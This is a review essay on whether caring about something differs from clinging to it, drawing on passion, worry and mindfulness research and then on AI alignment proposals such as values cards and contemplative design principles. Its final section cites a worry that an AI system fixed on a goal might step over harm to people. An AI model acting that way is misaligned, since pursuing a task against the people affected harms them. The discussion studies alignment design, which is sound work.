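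Social psychologists have long used factor analysis to study the strength of attitudes, meaning people's evaluations of things such as a policy or a candidate. Krosnick and colleagues (1993), in *Attitude Strength*, listed the features that distinguish stable and consequential attitudes from others. These features include importance (how much a person cares about the issue), certainty (how sure she is of her view), extremity (how far her view is from neutral) and accessibility (how readily it comes to mind). Some of the features were closely related, but most were not, so a single factor could not represent them all.

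*Attitude Strength and Resistance Processes* found more order, reducing five measures to two factors. One was commitment to a position, and the other was embeddedness, or how closely an attitude is connected to a person's self-concept and values. People who scored high on either were more inclined to act on their attitudes. But more committed people also thought about and judged the evidence more selectively, and their views became more extreme. Two people could therefore be equally ready to act on a view and still hold it in different ways.

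The number of factors depends partly on which questions researchers include, so a study with five measures can't show that a longer list would also reduce to two factors. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) concluded that "attitude strength" is only an umbrella term. Strong attitudes tend to last, resist change and influence what people do, but different causes produce these effects through different processes.

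These results support Burdman's suspicion that strength is not one quantity, although an attitude is not quite a desire. A voter can be certain that a tax is unfair and hardly want anything done about it. The results also provide some empirical support for Michael Smith's distinction between certitude and importance. They provide little evidence about clinging, because nobody in these studies rated how tight or desperate a concern felt.

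### Two ways of loving an activity

Robert Vallerand's research on passion comes much closer. In *Les Passions de l'Âme* (2003), Vallerand, Blanchard and colleagues defined a passion as a strong inclination towards an activity that a person likes, finds important and spends time and energy on. They distinguished two types. Someone with a harmonious passion for the guitar has freely made it part of her identity and can decide when to play and stop. Someone with an obsessive passion also loves the guitar but feels compelled to play, either because her self-esteem or social acceptance depends on it or because she can no longer control her excitement.

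The first study asked 539 college students about an activity they loved. They named more than 150 activities, most often dance, hockey and skiing, and spent an average of about eight hours a week on their chosen one. The researchers used factor analysis to select seven statements for each type of passion from an initial 34. The harmonious statements include "This activity is in harmony with the other activities in my life", and the obsessive ones include "I cannot live without it". The correlation between the two scores was 0.46, so students who scored higher on one type tended to score higher on the other.

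Because the two scores overlap, Vallerand and colleagues mostly reported partial correlations, which measure how one type of passion relates to something else with the other type held constant. Harmonious passion correlated with positive emotions during the activity (0.46), while obsessive passion did not (−0.02). When something prevented students from doing the activity, those with more obsessive passion felt worse (0.55), but those with more harmonious passion did not (−0.04). Obsessive passion also correlated with conflict between the activity and the rest of life (0.50).

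This looks like Carlsmith's contrast between clinging and caring, but how much students valued the activity was more strongly correlated with obsessive passion (partial correlation 0.57) than with harmonious passion (0.37). So the obsessive students may have felt worse when they couldn't play partly because playing mattered more to them. Some of the statements are also ambiguous. A person might agree that she can't live without music because she is desperate about it or because she loves it very much.

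### Cycling through a Quebec winter

In the best-known of the original studies, the researchers recruited 59 recreational cyclists at two public events in August and measured their passion for cycling. Montreal gets about two metres of snow a year, which makes winter cycling hazardous. The following February, the researchers emailed the cyclists to ask whether they were still riding, and 17 were. These 17 had averaged 4.47 out of 7 for obsessive passion in August, compared with 2.83 for the other 42. The two groups hardly differed in harmonious passion (5.76 and 5.47) or in how many hours a week they had cycled in August (9.71 and 9.64).

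The equal hours are some evidence that both groups had wanted to cycle about equally in good weather. But the researchers didn't hold constant how much the cyclists valued cycling, and if the students are any guide, the winter cyclists valued it more. We can estimate how much this might matter. The correlation between obsessive passion and winter cycling was 0.49. Suppose that valuing cycling had a correlation of 0.6 with obsessive passion and 0.5 with riding in winter. With valuation held constant, the correlation between obsessive passion and winter cycling would be

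(0.49 − 0.6 × 0.5) / √((1 − 0.6²)(1 − 0.5²)) ≈ 0.27.

On these assumptions, a stronger desire to cycle would explain almost half of the result. To explain all of it, valuation would need a correlation of about 0.8 with winter cycling, which seems too high for a decision that also depends on whether someone owns a car. These figures are all rough because there were only 59 cyclists.

Two other studies in the same paper have similar gaps. One followed 205 football players over a season. Those with more harmonious passion came to feel more positive emotion in their lives generally, and those with more obsessive passion came to feel more negative emotion. The analysis controlled for the players' reasons for playing, such as enjoyment or external pressure, but not for how much they valued football. The last study compared 75 gamblers who had just asked the Montreal Casino to bar them with 71 regular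 visitors. The barred gamblers scored far higher for obsessive passion (5.12 against 2.93) and about the same for harmonious passion. But they were recalling how they had felt before they decided to quit, and people who have just had themselves barred are likely to remember their gambling as out of control.

Vallerand's theory also explains obsessive passion partly by an additional desire. If a cyclist rides through snow because her self-esteem depends on being a cyclist, she wants something that a friend with a harmonious passion for cycling doesn't want, or wants less. She may also cling to cycling, but the Passion Scale can't distinguish between the two explanations.

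### What the meta-analyses add

Curran, Hill and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 94 studies in a meta-analysis, *The psychology of passion*, and largely confirmed the original pattern. Each partial correlation below is an average across studies, with the other type of passion held constant.

| Outcome | Harmonious passion | Obsessive passion |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotion | 0.35 | 0.03 |
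| Negative emotion | −0.12 | 0.25 |
| Rumination | −0.02 | 0.47 |
| Conflict with the rest of life | −0.24 | 0.37 |
| Hours per week | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Objective performance | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The figure for rumination, or repeated dwelling on something, is the most relevant to the all-night searcher. It comes from only five samples with 822 people, and falls to 0.34 after a correction for possible unpublished studies. In the last row, neither type of passion had a clear connection with performance, which counts against the idea that people need to be obsessive to excel.

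Curran and colleagues controlled only for the other type of passion, not for how much people valued the activity. The obsessive people spent more hours on their activities, which again suggests that they may have wanted them more. All but 26 of the 1,308 correlations in the analysis came from people questioned at a single time, so they can't show whether obsessive passion causes rumination or the reverse. Obsessive passion was associated with slightly lower life satisfaction in individualist cultures but higher life satisfaction in collectivist ones.

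Holding one kind of passion constant makes results for the other harder to interpret. *Financially focused self-concept and problem lottery gambling* reports that people with more harmonious passion for the lottery had more gambling problems, but fewer once obsessive passion was held constant. Harmonious passion may protect people, but the reversal could also be a statistical effect of removing what the two scores share, which is a strong inclination to gamble. What remains of harmonious passion may be little more than a feeling of being in control, which is only part of loving an activity.

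Later meta-analyses have focused on work. *Passion at Work* combined 106 samples totalling 38,481 people and found that results vary with the definition of passion. Zhao and Liu, in *Entrepreneurial Passion*, found that Vallerand's scale predicts outcomes better when researchers keep the original wording and ask about a specific object. Measures of clinging would probably work better if they asked about a specific object too, because a person may cling to her health but not to her job. Researchers could also easily control for valuation, because newer versions of the Passion Scale already include statements such as "This activity is important for me". They now use these statements mainly to decide who counts as passionate.

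### Worry that leads somewhere

In a review called *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought* (2008), the psychologist Edward Watkins found that going over the same problem again and again can contribute to depression, anxiety and poor health, but can also help people plan, recover from upsetting events and take up healthier habits. The outcome depends partly on whether the thoughts are positive or negative, how concrete they are, and the person's mood and circumstances. A woman with a lump might ask herself why this always happens to her, or what she needs to tell the doctor on Thursday. If she is already anxious, the first, more abstract question is more likely to make things worse.

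This distinction explains part of the lump case without appealing to how anything feels. Both women could think about the lump 40 times in a night, and one could use the first few thoughts to write a list of questions. But concreteness can't be the whole explanation, because comparing survival rates on one web page after another is concrete and can still go on all night.

Worry about climate change is useful for studying these differences because the threat is real and people can act on it to some extent. Bas Verplanken and Deborah Roy surveyed 132 people for *"My Worries Are Rational, Climate Change Is Not"* (2013). People who habitually worried about the environment were no more prone to pathological worry than others, but they had more favourable attitudes to protecting the environment and did more to protect it. Verplanken and Roy called this worry constructive. It might also just be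 a sign of how much people cared, since those who care more should both worry more and do more.

Results are less encouraging when researchers ask about more severe symptoms. In *Development and Validation of a Measure of Climate Change Anxiety* (2020), Susan Clayton and Bryan Karazsia asked Americans about losing sleep, struggling to concentrate and being unable to work or enjoy time with friends. People with more of these symptoms had stronger emotions about climate change but did not do more about it. Later studies with the same questions have had mixed results.

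In a survey of 12,246 people in 32 countries, Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) found that people with more negative emotions about climate change had lower well-being in 31 of the countries. These people also did more for the environment in 24 countries, but took part in more activism in only 12. One plausible reason the countries differ is that people can't act on their worry if protest is dangerous or they have no money to spare.

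Together these surveys suggest that worry accompanies action when it is moderate and concrete and the worrier has something useful to do, but accompanies only distress when it disrupts her sleep and concentration. This fits Kurth's defence of milder anxiety, and also the two people with the lump, since neither has much left to do after booking an appointment. But the surveys don't show that disruptive worry is a different way of holding the same concern. To show that, researchers would have to compare people who care equally about the climate, for instance by matching them on how much of their own money they would give to reduce emissions.

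### Scales of letting go

Some psychologists have tried to measure directly whether people hold things in a relaxed way. In *A Scale to Measure Nonattachment* (2010), Baljinder Sahdra, Phillip Shaver and Kirk Brown published a 30-item questionnaire that draws on Buddhist ideas. Respondents say, for example, whether they can accept events without hanging on to them or pushing them away. Hugh Rogers, Alice Shires and Bruno Cayoun published the Equanimity Scale-16 in 2021. Its two factors are experiential acceptance (a willingness to have unpleasant thoughts and feelings) and non-reactivity (an ability to have them without being driven to respond).

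Non-reactivity is close to what distinguishes the woman who lets the thought of cancer pass from the one who reaches for her phone. The scales are useful for finding out whether meditators differ from other people, but they have a weakness as measures of clinging, because somebody who cares about very little can also move on easily and rarely feel driven to respond. If she and Carlsmith's calm woman both score high, we can't tell from their scores which one cares without clinging. The scales also measure how a person reacts in general, so they can't show that someone is calm about her work but frantic about her son.

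A better questionnaire would measure two things about a single concern. Respondents could say how much they would give up to protect their health, and separately how clenched or driven they feel when they think about it. Factor analysis could then test whether their answers require two factors. Even a single factor wouldn't refute Carlsmith, because he expects people to cling most to what they care about most.

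### Treatments that leave the concern alone

If clinging is distinct from caring, a treatment should be able to reduce one without reducing the other. Mindfulness training for smokers seems to do something similar. Smokers learn to notice a craving as a set of bodily sensations and wait for it to pass, instead of avoiding cigarettes or distracting themselves. In a trial published in 2011 by Judson Brewer and colleagues, 88 smokers received either this training or a standard programme from the American Lung Association. Seventeen weeks after the start, 31% of the mindfulness group were not smoking, compared with 6% of the others.

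Hani Elwafi and colleagues (2013), in *Mindfulness training for smoking cessation*, looked more closely at 33 smokers who had received the mindfulness training. Normally, the more a person craves cigarettes, the more she smokes. By the end of treatment, this connection was weaker among those who had practised mindfulness more often during ordinary activities, so apparently they could have a craving without acting on it.

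This result fits the view that desires can be held in different ways, but it has other possible explanations. On the action-based theory of desire, a craving that no longer moves someone to smoke has become weaker, whatever she says about how it feels. The smokers may also have come to want more strongly to quit. Another concern is statistical, since once many people have almost stopped smoking, the amount they smoke hardly varies and so can't correlate much with craving. Elwafi and colleagues had no comparison group in this analysis, and the smokers who practised more may have been more determined from the start.

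Smokers also want to lose their craving for cigarettes, whereas the anxious woman doesn't want to lose her desire for health. Patients with generalised anxiety disorder, who worry excessively about many things for months, are therefore a better comparison. Alexandra Roy and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 65 of them to their usual care, with or without a mindfulness app called Unwinding Anxiety. Its short lessons taught users to see worry as a habit and to become curious about how it feels. After two months, anxiety scores had fallen by 67% in the app group and by 14% in the other.

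The researchers also examined the order of the changes. Patients who used the app became less reactive to their thoughts and worried less in the first month, and those who worried less in the first month were less anxious by the second. We would expect this if they had come to hold their concerns more loosely. But reactivity and worry changed in the same month, so either could have caused the other. The patients without the app also received no new treatment, so part of the difference between the groups may come from the hope and attention that any new treatment brings. Brewer, the senior researcher, developed the app and had a financial interest in it.

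Metacognitive therapy is a more demanding comparison. Adrian Wells developed it on the theory that people worry persistently because of what they believe about worrying. They may think that worry keeps them prepared, but also that they can't control it and that it will harm them. A cognitive behavioural therapist might help the woman with the lump to reconsider how likely cancer is, or how badly she would cope. A metacognitive therapist leaves those questions aside and might ask her to postpone her worrying until a set time the next day, so that she discovers that she can put it off.

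Hans Nordahl and colleagues compared the two treatments in a Norwegian trial published in 2018. They randomly assigned 81 adults with generalised anxiety disorder to metacognitive therapy (32), cognitive behavioural therapy (28) or a waiting list (21). Both treatments helped. By a standard measure of worry, 65% of the metacognitive group had recovered after treatment, compared with 38% of the cognitive behavioural group. Wells was one of the researchers, but so was Thomas Borkovec, who had helped to develop the cognitive behavioural treatment used in the trial.

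This is the best of the three trials for Carlsmith's purposes, because patients improved more when the therapist didn't dispute their fears. It suggests that people can find relief without anyone persuading them that the danger is small. A change in belief could still explain the result, though the belief would be about searching rather than cancer. A woman who stops thinking that searching keeps her safe has one less reason to search, and a preference theorist would readily accept that account. A patient who worries less may also come to think the danger is smaller without her therapist's help.

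### The missing measurement

The main outcomes of these trials were smoking, anxiety and worry. None of them measured whether patients still cared as much about what they had been worrying about. This makes sense in a clinic, where the aim is to relieve suffering. But the published results would look the same whether a patient's relief came from a lower estimate of the danger or a weaker desire to avoid it.

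One existing questionnaire comes close to filling the gap. The Valued Living Questionnaire, which Kelly Wilson and colleagues described in 2010, is popular with therapists who encourage patients to accept their feelings and act on their values. Patients rate ten areas of life, such as parenting and looking after their bodies, on how important each is to them and how consistently they have acted on it. Researchers usually multiply the two ratings for each area and average the results. This combines two things we would need to keep separate, because a patient's score can stay the same when she cares less about her health but looks after it better. "Looking after my body" is also much broader than not having cancer.

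A trial that could settle the matter would begin by having each patient name her greatest worry. Suppose it is that a lump is cancer. Before and after treatment, researchers would measure her distress, how often she thinks about the lump and how long she spends searching. They would also ask for three other things:

- her estimate of the chance that the lump is cancer
- how many extra clinic visits she would accept to cut a stated risk of late-found cancer from 2% to 1%
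- how much she would pay for an early result that couldn't affect her treatment

The second question specifies the risk so that her answer depends on how much she wants to avoid late-found cancer, not on how likely she thinks it is. Visits are a better measure than gambles between health outcomes, because if every stage of cancer came to bother her proportionally less, her choices between gambles would stay the same, as with Wiese's meditator. To discourage careless answers, researchers could offer some of the visits for real and record whether she turned up.

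If her estimate falls from 10% to 3% as her distress falls, a change of belief may explain her relief. If she would have accepted eight visits before treatment and now accepts two, she seems to care less. If both answers stay the same while she searches less and sleeps better, Carlsmith's explanation becomes much more plausible. The third question, about the desire for certainty, is harder to interpret. A woman who stops clinging might well pay less for an early result, but so might one who lost a separate desire to know. It would therefore help to see whether patients who receive bad news stop searching.

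The timing of the questions would also matter. While she is clinging, a patient may say that she would accept any number of visits, so a lower answer after treatment might reflect better judgement rather than less concern. Researchers could reduce this problem by also asking at calm moments before treatment and comparing her with untreated patients at equally calm moments.

Such a trial would have to be large, because it is harder to show that something has stayed the same than that it has changed. Suppose researchers want to show that the difference in how much treated and untreated patients care is less than a fifth of a standard deviation. If there is no difference, they need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of showing that it is below this limit by the usual statistical standard. Adjusting for patients' answers from before treatment could halve that number if those answers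 predicted half of the variation in later ones. Roy and colleagues had about 30 in each group. A trial of that size could easily find no significant change in how much patients cared even if many of them had come to care much less.

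## Describing values by what people attend to: a proposal from AI research

The number of clinic visits a patient would accept shows how much she wants to avoid late-found cancer, but not what matters to her about avoiding it. AI researchers face the same limit because they train chatbots on people's choices. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people read two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict these choices by giving each answer a single score, then train the chatbot to give answers that score highly. If people value something that the score doesn't reflect, this training won't steer the chatbot towards it.

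### What a choice leaves out

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues call the thinking behind this method preferentist. Preferentists hold that preferences adequately represent human values, and that being rational means satisfying one's preferences as fully as possible. On this view, an AI system should satisfy the preferences of its user, or the combined preferences of everyone it serves.

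People don't always choose what they prefer, so researchers usually assume that choice is partly random. In the most common model, the probability that someone chooses an option c is proportional to

exp(β × EU(c)),

where EU(c) is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. If one answer is worth a point more than another, someone with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time, and someone with a β of 3 picks it 95% of the time. But a person with a β of 1 would also pick it 95% of the time if it were worth three points more. Her choices between the two answers therefore can't show whether she prefers one strongly or just chooses steadily.

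This model could describe the distressed people in the urn experiment, who chose less reliably when they could lose money, by giving them a lower β and leaving their utilities unchanged. It doesn't fit the searcher, though, because she does the same thing all night, which is too regular to be noise.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object more fundamentally that preference is a "thin" concept. A utility represents only that a person prefers one option to another, not why. Suppose two people choose the same chatbot answer, one because it is kind and the other because it is accurate. Their choices look identical, but we need to know their reasons to predict what each will choose when the kind answer is inaccurate. People usually explain such reasons with "thick" concepts like honesty, beauty or health, which both describe and evaluate a thing.

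In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how common the preferentist approach is. They annotated 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. Of the 94 papers, 82% used preferences in place of values, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. A thin description of values appeared in 66%, and a thick one in only 3%.

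The sample probably exaggerates the pattern. Smart and colleagues collected papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited at least one of four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in their titles. Annotators agreed only 53% of the time on whether a description was thin or thick. They agreed about 85% of the time on the use of preferences and utility maximisation, so those figures are more reliable.

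### From attention to a values card

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, propose asking people what they pay attention to when they choose. They call each of these criteria an attentional policy. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend might attend to whether it is open and whether it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. The opening hours matter to her only as a means to having dinner, but she may see attending to intimacy as part of living well. If so, Klingefjord and colleagues call that policy constitutive. They define a value as a set of constitutive policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

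This definition divides some familiar values into several. One person who values honesty attends to how strong her evidence is, another to how a listener might misunderstand her, and a third to bodily sensations of "openness or constriction" that she uses to judge whether she really endorses what she is saying. All three could rank honesty above tact and still behave differently in a difficult conversation.

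Klingefjord and colleagues collected values by having the language model GPT-4 interview people about how a chatbot should answer a contentious question. One question came from a Christian girl who was considering an abortion. A participant replied that abortion was murder and that the girl should do what Jesus would want. The interviewer then asked the participant about a decision of her own. She recalled that in college she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion. She had been scared and worried, and hadn't fully considered the consequences. She said she now thinks about how others would feel and looks to the Bible for guidance.

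The interviewer summarized this in a short "values card" titled "Religious Adherence". It listed four things to attend to: situations where the user's religious beliefs guide her decisions, feelings of loyalty and blessing when she follows them, actions that fit them, and the consequences of not following them. The participant agreed, but only for Christians, because she thought it wrong to encourage anyone in another faith. The interviewer assured her that the card concerned only her own conversations with the chatbot. This assurance was doubtful, because the study aimed to combine everyone's cards into guidance for one system.

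To combine the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues ask which values are wiser. A person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by it, she no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what mattered about the old one, or balance it against something else. GPT-4 writes stories about people who move from one value to another, and participants say whether the person in each story became wiser. In one story, a parent who wanted to instil discipline realises that she really wanted her child to feel a sense of achievement, and that curiosity is a more effective way to get there. If most participants say she became wiser, the researchers add an arrow from discipline to curiosity to their "moral graph". An algorithm originally designed to rank web pages then finds the wisest values for each context, giving more weight to arrows from values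 that are themselves highly ranked.

### What the study found

The study recruited 500 Americans representative of the country in age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions, about the abortion, a boy who wouldn't do his homework, or the weapons rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The median participant took 15 minutes. About 97% ended up with a values card, and the final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Afterwards, 89.1% felt the process had represented them well. When participants saw their own value beside a wiser and a less wise one, 89% thought its position was fair.

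Klingefjord and colleagues also looked at 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The most common value among them was "Informed Autonomy", which rose towards the top of the ranking as more people's judgements came in, although it fell slightly in a simple count of votes. This suggests that the method can give weight to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance, but it is only one example.

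Participants may have agreed about wisdom partly because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like an improvement. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. The cards are also limited as psychological evidence because, although people recognised themselves in their cards, nobody observed what they attended to when they made real choices.

### Preferences, text and thick models

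*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) places values cards in a wider class of "thick models of value", which specify what counts as a value and how values relate to one another. Klingefjord and Lowe also co-wrote this paper, so it develops the earlier proposals more than it independently supports them. The paper compares thick models with two rivals.

Edelman and colleagues criticise one rival, the preferentist approach, for mixing values with everything else that affects choice, including addiction, impulse and social pressure. Someone who puts her career before her relationships has the same preference ranking whether she is ambitious or giving in to her family's expectations. Economists can exclude choices that people make while addicted or badly informed, but Edelman and colleagues reply that deciding what to exclude requires a view about what is good for people.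 A preferentist could answer that a person's own preferences about her preferences can supply that view, at least when she is calm.

The other alternative to values cards is to write values as ordinary text, as developers do when they give a chatbot a list of principles. Text can express reasons, but it can also be vague. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, "be helpful" might mean giving the answers, refusing so that the student learns, or explaining the ideas without solving the problems. Values cards are also text, so their advantage must come from the interview and the rules about what may go on a card.

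The comparison is somewhat uneven because Edelman and colleagues list familiar harms under preferences, such as endless scrolling on social media, but hopes under thick models. One hope is for an assistant that recognises that a user who asks about health wants "vitality and joy" rather than the longest possible life. They admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical" and have few implementations.

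### What the searcher attends to

Suppose we interviewed the two women with the lump. The searcher might say she attends to survival rates, symptoms like her own and stories of doctors who missed a tumour. The calm woman might attend to whether the lump changes, what her doctor will need to know and who else needs her that evening. We learn more from these lists than from a ranking in which one woman puts searching above sleep and the other puts it below. They also help us predict what each woman will do next. The searcher will probably open a page about missed tumours, and the calm woman will probably write down the date she found the lump.

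But if the interviewer asked the searcher whether reading survival rates at three in the morning was part of living well, she would probably say no. Policies like that would then be left off her card, which might end up the same as the calm woman's. Similarly, the participant behind "Religious Adherence" said how scared she had been in college, but her card mentions only loyalty and blessing. This is reasonable if the aim is to guide a chatbot by what people endorse, but it means that values cards tend to leave out clinging by design.

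Identical cards would be some evidence for Carlsmith's view, since the women would seem to share a value and differ in how they hold it. The complete lists, before the interviewer removes anything, are harder to interpret, because clinging may cause the searcher to attend to frightening things, or attending to them may cause her to cling. The difference might not show up in the lists at all, since both women might attend to the same survival rates while only one feels clenched. The person who notices openness and constriction when she speaks might realise sooner that she is clinging, but she can attend to that feeling and still have it.

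The moral graph can also describe letting go. The searcher may at first choose by "be certain before I sleep" and later by "do what will help". If she no longer needs the old criterion, Klingefjord and colleagues would say she has gained a wiser value. This describes some people well, especially those who realise they wanted certainty only for the sake of their health. But in this description, what she values changes when she lets go, whereas Carlsmith thinks she can go on valuing the same thing.

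### Criteria as features of a utility function

A preferentist can accept the interviews and put their results into a utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe this reply themselves. Each evaluative concept becomes a feature, and the function multiplies an option's score on each feature by a weight and adds the results. Suppose that a night of searching scores 2 for certainty and 0 for rest, and a night of sleep scores 0 and 5. A woman who gives certainty a weight of 3 and rest a weight of 1 values searching at 6 and sleep at 5. A second woman, who gives each a weight of 1, values searching at 2 and sleep at 5. Health could have the same weight for both women. The first woman would then differ in having a stronger desire for certainty, which is the explanation from an additional desire.

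Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two answers. The first is that the features may be too complex to treat as simple inputs. For example, judging whether an action is helpful requires working out what the other person is trying to do and whether the action brings it closer. This isn't a strong objection, because a preferentist can use any procedure, however complicated, to calculate a feature's score. The second is that a sum with fixed weights assumes people can always trade their values against one another. Those who agree with Anderson that people value things in different ways will doubt this, and preferences may be incomplete as a result. Even when people do make trade-offs, the weights don't explain why they make those particular ones.

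Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose to model a decision in three stages. A person evaluates her options by several separate standards, combines the results as far as she can, and then decides. Clinging could plausibly affect how she combines the results, though their proposal isn't about anxiety. Both women might judge equally well how much each option would do for their health, sleep and families. The calm woman then weighs these against one another. The searcher, while she is frightened, might let any gain in safety, however doubtful, override everything else. By day she might weigh them as the calm woman does.

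On this model, two people could have the same standards, apply them equally well and still choose differently. A preferentist could describe the result with separate rankings for night and day, but the three stages add a claim about which part of her thinking has changed. We could test that claim by asking her at night to rate each option by each standard separately. If her ratings matched her daytime ones but her choice didn't, the change would be in how she combines the ratings. The model doesn't explain why fear would have this effect.

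### AI systems that hold their goals lightly

*Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) directly addresses how an AI system holds a goal. Laukkonen and colleagues worry that a system could become stuck on a goal, like a climber so intent on reaching the summit of Everest that he steps over an injured person. They suggest designing systems around four principles drawn from Buddhism. Mindfulness means monitoring one's own reasoning. Emptiness means treating every goal and belief as provisional. Non-duality means not drawing a sharp line between oneself and others, and boundless care means concern for everyone's suffering. They hope to shape how a system encodes its goals instead of specifying every goal.

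They express emptiness with a number, α, which sets how much an agent relies on its prior expectations. Their formula implies that, after an observation o, the agent's estimate of the probability of a state s is proportional to

p(o | s) × p(s)^α,

where p(s) is the prior probability of the state and p(o | s) is how likely the observation would be in that state. When α is 1, this is the ordinary rule for learning from evidence. Laukkonen and colleagues propose lowering α so that the agent holds its priors lightly.

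The lump case shows that this is different from not clinging. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance of cancer, so the odds are 1 to 9, and she has no new evidence. If α falls to one half, the odds become the square root of 1/9, or 1 to 3. Holding her belief lightly in this sense has raised her estimate to 25%, whereas Carlsmith's calm woman keeps hers at 10%.

The formula works no better for goals, which this framework also represents as priors. If an agent's prior favours health over illness by 4 to 1, lowering α to one half reduces this to 2 to 1. The formula therefore represents a lightly held goal as a weaker one, which is the confusion Carlsmith wanted to avoid. Laukkonen and colleagues see a related danger that emptiness and non-duality may not be enough to make a system benevolent, so they add boundless care to supply the motive.

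They also tested the four principles as instructions to GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024. The model answered 100 potentially harmful requests from a safety benchmark, with and without the instructions, and GPT-4o scored the answers out of 100. The average was 59.4 without instructions and 74.7 with all four principles together. The emptiness principle alone raised the average to 64.7, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.19). A longer procedure, in which the model first reflected on beliefs it might hold too tightly, averaged 68.9.

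These scores are weak evidence that the model held any goal differently. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40% of the score, and the combined instructions asked for compassion and reflection, so the model may just have written in the style the scoring rewarded. A more relevant test would give a system with these instructions a long task, then show it evidence that finishing would hurt someone. If it stopped, but worked as hard and gave up as much to finish as a system without the instructions when there was no such evidence, it would have become less rigid without caring less about the task.
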